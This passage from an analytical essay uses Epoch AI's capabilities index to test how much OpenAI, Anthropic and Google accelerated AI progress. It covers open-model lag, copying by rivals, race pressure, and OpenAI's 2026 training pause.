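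The guess that Google and others were about six months from releasing their own chatbots is easier to test, since it also assumes GPT-3. The index does not score the first ChatGPT, but a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored 112.64. Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 both scored higher in July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT came out. If the first ChatGPT was no better than the June version, six months was a good guess for those two companies. Google's first model to score above that level was Gemini 1.0 Pro, in December 2023, but PaLM 2, which Google released in May, has no score.

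### Companies that follow the leaders

No company other than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has set a record on the index since GPT-4. Many of the others publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or about eight points, since January. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months and seven points.

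How far open models lag depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and at about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautioned that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them may use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting can lower the models' scores.

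GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, shows how large the disagreement can be for a single model. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used an index from the company Artificial Analysis and found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.2 scores below GPT-5.4 and only reaches a level that Gemini 3 Pro had passed seven months earlier.

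A lag of four to seven months seems hard to reconcile with the estimate that timelines would lengthen by 5 to 10 years if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stopped. If the followers could keep improving at the same pace without the leaders, stopping the three labs would delay AGI by only those few months. If the followers depend on the leaders to show them what works, they might slow down sharply once they had used up the leaders' latest ideas. The lag would be the same in either case while the leaders are still working.

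DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scored 149.73, almost the same as GPT-5 had eight and a half months earlier. Epoch estimates that it took about a seventh as much computing to train, though Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative. So a latecomer can reach an old level with much less computing, as the hardware overhang argument assumes. But the saving could come from DeepSeek's own methods, from published research or from studying the leaders' models, and only the savings from its own methods would certainly have been possible if the leaders had never existed.

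### How much did rivals copy?

The estimates in years depend mainly on others copying OpenAI, because they assume that hardly anyone would have trained very large language models without it. Epoch's table gives estimates of the computing used to train some older models that have no score, which makes it possible to look at what Google was doing before GPT-3.

In October 2019 Google published T5, a language model trained with about 17 times as much computing as GPT-2. GPT-3, published in May 2020, used about nine times as much as T5. OpenAI was therefore well ahead, but Google was also building larger language models. This counts against the claim that few organisations would have bet on larger models, although GPT-2 had come out eight months before T5 and may have encouraged Google.

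By April 2022 Google had trained PaLM with about 76 times as much computing as T5, a nearly sixfold increase each year. At that pace it would have reached GPT-3's scale early in 2021, about eight months after OpenAI. But GPT-3 may have prompted some of that increase. If Google had increased its computing only 2.4-fold a year without GPT-3, it would have reached that scale in the spring of 2022, two years after OpenAI. Both delays are shorter than three years, but a model of that size was only one of the things Google needed to release a product like ChatGPT, and another was the desire to release one.

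Some companies clearly did follow OpenAI. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In 2022 Meta released OPT, also with 175 billion, and a project led by Hugging Face released BLOOM, with 176 billion. Independent projects would be unlikely to choose such similar sizes. The calculation that leaves out one lab assumes Meta could have built a model like OPT without OpenAI, but OPT's size suggests that Meta was reproducing OpenAI's work.

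Copying may also have changed the pace of the whole field. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time several labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI released its first reasoning model that September, and DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025.

Suppose OpenAI's example caused the whole increase in pace. If rivals would otherwise have discovered reasoning models a year later, the field would have moved at a little over half the speed during that year and ended it almost six months behind. If nobody else had ever found the method, the level GPT-5.5 Pro reached in April 2026 would have come about 17 months later. Both delays are longer than the 130 days in the table, which is how long DeepSeek took to match o1-mini after OpenAI had shown that it was possible.

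Attributing the whole increase to OpenAI probably overstates its effect, because growth seems to have sped up five months before OpenAI released a reasoning model. But Epoch estimated the date of the speedup from scattered releases, so the order of events is uncertain. As with chatbots, only part of either delay might remain by the time AGI arrived.

### Race pressure and the 2026 pauses

Leaving a lab out of the record also means assuming that its rivals would have released their models on the same dates without it. This is hard to believe of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out on the same day. In the twelve months to June 2026, Epoch's table lists nine release dates for Anthropic's models and 13 for OpenAI's, and the companies share two of those dates. If they chose working days at random, they would share two or more dates about 7% of the time. The overlap is therefore weak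 evidence that they react to each other, and weaker still if both prefer the same days of the week. It is also poor evidence of how much they react, since a company can easily move an announcement by a few days.

The estimate that Anthropic brought advanced AI forward by three to five months, over a period that ended in 2023, is based entirely on race pressure. Anthropic had no model within four points of GPT-4 on the index until Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, so it contributed nothing directly to the record during that period. Only evidence about OpenAI's decisions could confirm or refute the estimate, such as internal plans showing when OpenAI had intended to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 before it heard about Claude.

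A better test may come from August and September 2026, when OpenAI paused some of its training and shelved a planned release. If competition from OpenAI forces other labs to hurry, they should now take longer over safety testing or delay their own releases. But they might instead speed up, because the pause gives them a chance to overtake the leader. Karnofsky expected rivals to welcome Anthropic's departure for much the same reason.

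The index is too coarse to settle this. The record rose by about 16 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.5 Pro, so a rival that lost a month would fall behind by about 1.3 points. Epoch's confidence interval for GPT-5.5 Pro alone is nearly 12 points wide. New records also arrive at irregular intervals, so a rival's release could easily come a month late for reasons unrelated to OpenAI.

A useful test would compare what rivals did with what they had planned before they learned of the pauses. Their training schedules, chip orders and planned dates for safety tests would help, if the companies let outsiders see them. Forecasts of release dates recorded before the news would be a poorer substitute, but they are public.

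Even with such records, it would be hard to isolate OpenAI's influence. If the problems that led OpenAI to pause also worried its rivals, they might slow down out of caution rather than because competitive pressure had eased. A short pause also doesn't show what a permanent one would do, because rivals that expect OpenAI to return have little reason to change their plans.

The pause and the shelved release also provide different evidence, because pausing a training run temporarily reduces OpenAI's research, while shelving a release leaves the research in place but withholds a product from customers, investors and competitors. The shelved release is therefore the closer parallel to the argument over ChatGPT. Christiano's view that the release of ChatGPT made only a few weeks' difference could be tested by checking whether investors and rivals spend less after OpenAI withholds a model. The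 comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT's effect came partly from surprise, which had worn off by 2026.

Evidence from 2026 is also of little use for judging the years before OpenAI had strong competitors. For the estimates given in years, it would be more relevant to have records of what Google, Microsoft and Meta were planning in 2019 and 2020, who later moved from OpenAI to its rivals, and what those rivals could not do before those people arrived.
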